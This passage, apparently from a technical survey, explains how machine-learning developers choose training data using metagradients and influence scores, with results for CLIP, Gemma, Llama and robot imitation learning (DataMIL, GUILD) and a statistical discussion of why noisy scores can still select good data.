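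The target data came from the same tasks as the benchmarks, such as ImageNet's training images, but not from the test sets. The result therefore shows that the method can fit a dataset to tests known in advance, but not how much that dataset would help on unrelated tasks.

The program also departed from the simple algorithm by dividing the pool into eight parts and updating one part at a time. The sign rule tended to enlarge the dataset, because a helpful example can always gain a copy but a harmful one with a count of 0 cannot lose any. After some updates, Engstrom and colleagues therefore fixed the size of each part. They found that adding the examples with the best scores and removing those with the worst seemed to work better than making these choices at random.

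In a second experiment, they chose instructions for fine-tuning Gemma-2B with LoRA. The pool combined four public datasets, and the targets were BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. LESS, the competing method, selects data with an approximate influence score adapted to Adam:

| Training data | Accuracy on BBH | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| All instructions | 35.2% | 41.2% |
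| Chosen by LESS | 35.2% | 41.8% |
| Chosen by metagradient descent | 36.7% | 42.5% |

The gains over using all the data are 1.5 and 1.3 percentage points, much smaller than on DataComp. Engstrom and colleagues also saw signs of overfitting. The method adjusted 270,679 counts to lower the loss on only a handful of sample questions, so it could select data that helped with those questions but not with the task in general. They used separate validation questions to decide how many updates to make. For CLIP, they also computed the target loss on a new random part of the target data for each update.

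The same derivative can also identify changes to the training data that would harm a model.

### Looking a few steps ahead

Metagradient descent trains a new model for every update. A developer can instead choose data during a single run by drawing more candidates than needed at each step and training only on the best. Deng and colleagues studied how far ahead in training the developer should look when choosing.

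Their program scores each candidate by ∇φ(θₜ) · d, where φ is the loss on a small validation set and d is AdamW-influence's estimate of how increasing the candidate's weight at step t would change the parameters K steps later. The program keeps the candidates with the lowest scores. With K = 0, it considers only the immediate effect. Looking ahead to the end of training is impractical during the run, but the data can instead be scored offline on a completed run and the model retrained from scratch on the best part.

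A longer horizon captures more of what later training does to an example's effect, but it also accumulates more first-order error, especially at high learning rates. The best horizon should therefore shrink as the learning rate rises. Deng and colleagues found this pattern on a small digits network. Of the horizons they tried (2, 5, 10 and 25 steps), the best was 5 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻², 10 steps at 10⁻³ and 25 steps at 10⁻⁴. A horizon longer than 25 steps might have done better at the lowest rate, but they didn't test one.

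Choosing data during training with a short horizon matched or beat whole-run scores in all four of their main comparisons, two with digits networks and two with Llama 3.2-1B. The table shows the test perplexity of the Llama model after training on part of an instruction dataset called Tulu3. Lower is better, and the validation set had only 16 examples:

| Method | Full fine-tuning, half kept | Full fine-tuning, 80% kept | LoRA, half kept | LoRA, 80% kept |
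|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn, whole run | 2.152 | 2.175 | 1.955 | 1.910 |
| AdamW-influence, whole run | 1.957 | 1.939 | 1.868 | 1.872 |
| SGD-influence, during training | 2.029 | 2.055 | 1.810 | 1.872 |
| AdamW-influence, during training (K = 2) | 1.886 | 1.933 | 1.764 | 1.859 |

Selection during training with AdamW-influence gives the lowest perplexity in every column. Its lead over whole-run AdamW-influence is larger than the reported error bars when the program keeps half the data, but smaller when it keeps 80%. Deng and colleagues expect whole-run scores to remain competitive when training is short or the learning rate is small.

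They attribute the advantage to the smaller error of short horizons, but it could also come from scoring candidates on the model that is about to be updated, as selection during training always does. Whole-run scores describe a run on all the data and may no longer be accurate when the model is retrained on a subset. The experiment with different horizons is better evidence for their explanation because it changes only K. The comparisons also lack a run on randomly chosen data, so they rank the selection methods without showing how much any of them helps.

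### Choosing which robot data to collect

Selection matters even more when each example takes human work to produce. In imitation learning, a robot learns from demonstrations, which people often record by operating the robot remotely. The trained model, called a policy, chooses the robot's actions.

*DataMIL* (Dass, Khaddaj and colleagues, 2026) used metagradients to select from existing robot demonstrations. Scores for single moments were noisy because training used each moment only a few times, so *DataMIL* scored whole demonstrations or segments. The highest- and lowest-ranked data often came from the same robot or dataset. Lee and colleagues similarly found worked examples at both ends of their ranking for language models. *DataMIL*'s scoring took several times as much computation as training a policy on all the data.

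*GUILD* applies the scores before most of the data exists. Dass, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *GUILD*, consider a robot that will work somewhere with little opportunity to record demonstrations, such as a customer's kitchen. They have between 3 and 50 demonstrations of the target task and can record others elsewhere. Their system works in a loop:

1. A model that processes images and text proposes related tasks, such as putting a similar cup in a different sink.
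2. People or scripted programs record a few demonstrations of each.
3. The system trains a policy and uses MAGIC to compute how each demonstration affects the loss on the target demonstrations.
4. It averages the scores for each task and requests another batch, of 6 to 20 demonstrations, for the task with the best average.
5. It recomputes the scores after every batch. From time to time, it sends the ranking of tasks back to the first model and asks for new proposals.

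The derivative is exact only for a short training run of at most 500 steps in simulation and 300 for the real robot, and the system usually differentiates through only the last 50 to 100 of those steps. The final policy trains for 10,000 or 25,000 steps. This shortcut reduces the computation to 10 to 15 minutes per round on four GPUs, while recording a batch on the real robot takes 15 to 30 minutes.

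In simulation, GUILD matched or beat every alternative on three target tasks, with final success rates of 57% to 70%. The clearest test of the scores is to compare GUILD with collecting equal amounts of data for every proposed task. On four real-robot tasks, where both methods could propose any feasible task, GUILD improved average performance by about 25% over collecting data equally. The results for individual tasks are imprecise because each policy had only 20 trials per task, which gives a success rate near 50% a standard error of about 11 percentage points.

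GUILD also did better on average than eight roboticists who planned data collection for the simulated tasks, although some beat it on particular tasks. The roboticists did about as well as equal collection. Much of the benefit therefore comes from sensible proposals, and the scores add more.

Averaging by task reduces noise but does not guarantee a reliable score. Lee and colleagues' averages for categories of text, for example, were unstable. Dass, Nguyen and colleagues checked their averages by comparing datasets from different collection methods. The datasets' average scores had rank correlations of 0.75 and 0.78 with the success rates of policies trained on them in two simulated tasks, but −0.23 in the third. They point out that success rates on the third task varied little, which makes a correlation harder to detect.

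### Good selection with poor individual scores

Selecting training data by estimated scores can work even when most individual scores are nearly useless. Suppose the true effects of 10,000 examples are additive and follow a bell curve centered on zero, and the estimated scores have a correlation of only 0.05 with them. An estimated score then has the right sign only 51.6% of the time. If a developer keeps the half with the best scores, its total effect is about four standard deviations better than the average for random halves, because the small advantage per example adds up over 5,000 examples. The benefit is still only 5% of what perfect scores would give.

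A better model after selection is therefore evidence that the scores were right more often than chance, at least for groups of examples. It does not show that any particular score is accurate, and someone asking why a model gave a certain answer needs to know that. In metagradient descent, later updates can also correct earlier mistakes, so the final dataset may be good even if many of the scores used to build it were wrong.

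Comparing different scores within the same selection procedure is more informative. Replacing SGD-influence with AdamW-influence during training lowered the perplexity in all four columns of the Llama table, so the more accurate formula also led to better data selection in that experiment. But with LoRA and half the data kept, SGD-influence during training beat whole-run AdamW-influence, so how a developer uses the scores can matter as much as the formula. In one of *DataMIL*'s simulated tasks, selecting data with scores fitted to many retrained policies worked slightly better than selecting it with metagradients. Both methods produced far more successful policies than training on all the data.

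Failed selection does not prove that the scores were wrong either. Discarding half the data is a much larger change than the 1% removals where MAGIC's predictions are best, so even selection based on exact derivatives may work badly. The target loss can also be a poor measure of the real goal. Dass, Khaddaj and colleagues compared the two on one task and found that selecting data using a robot's loss on a few demonstrations worked only slightly worse than using its success rate, but they still describe that loss as a noisy predictor of performance.
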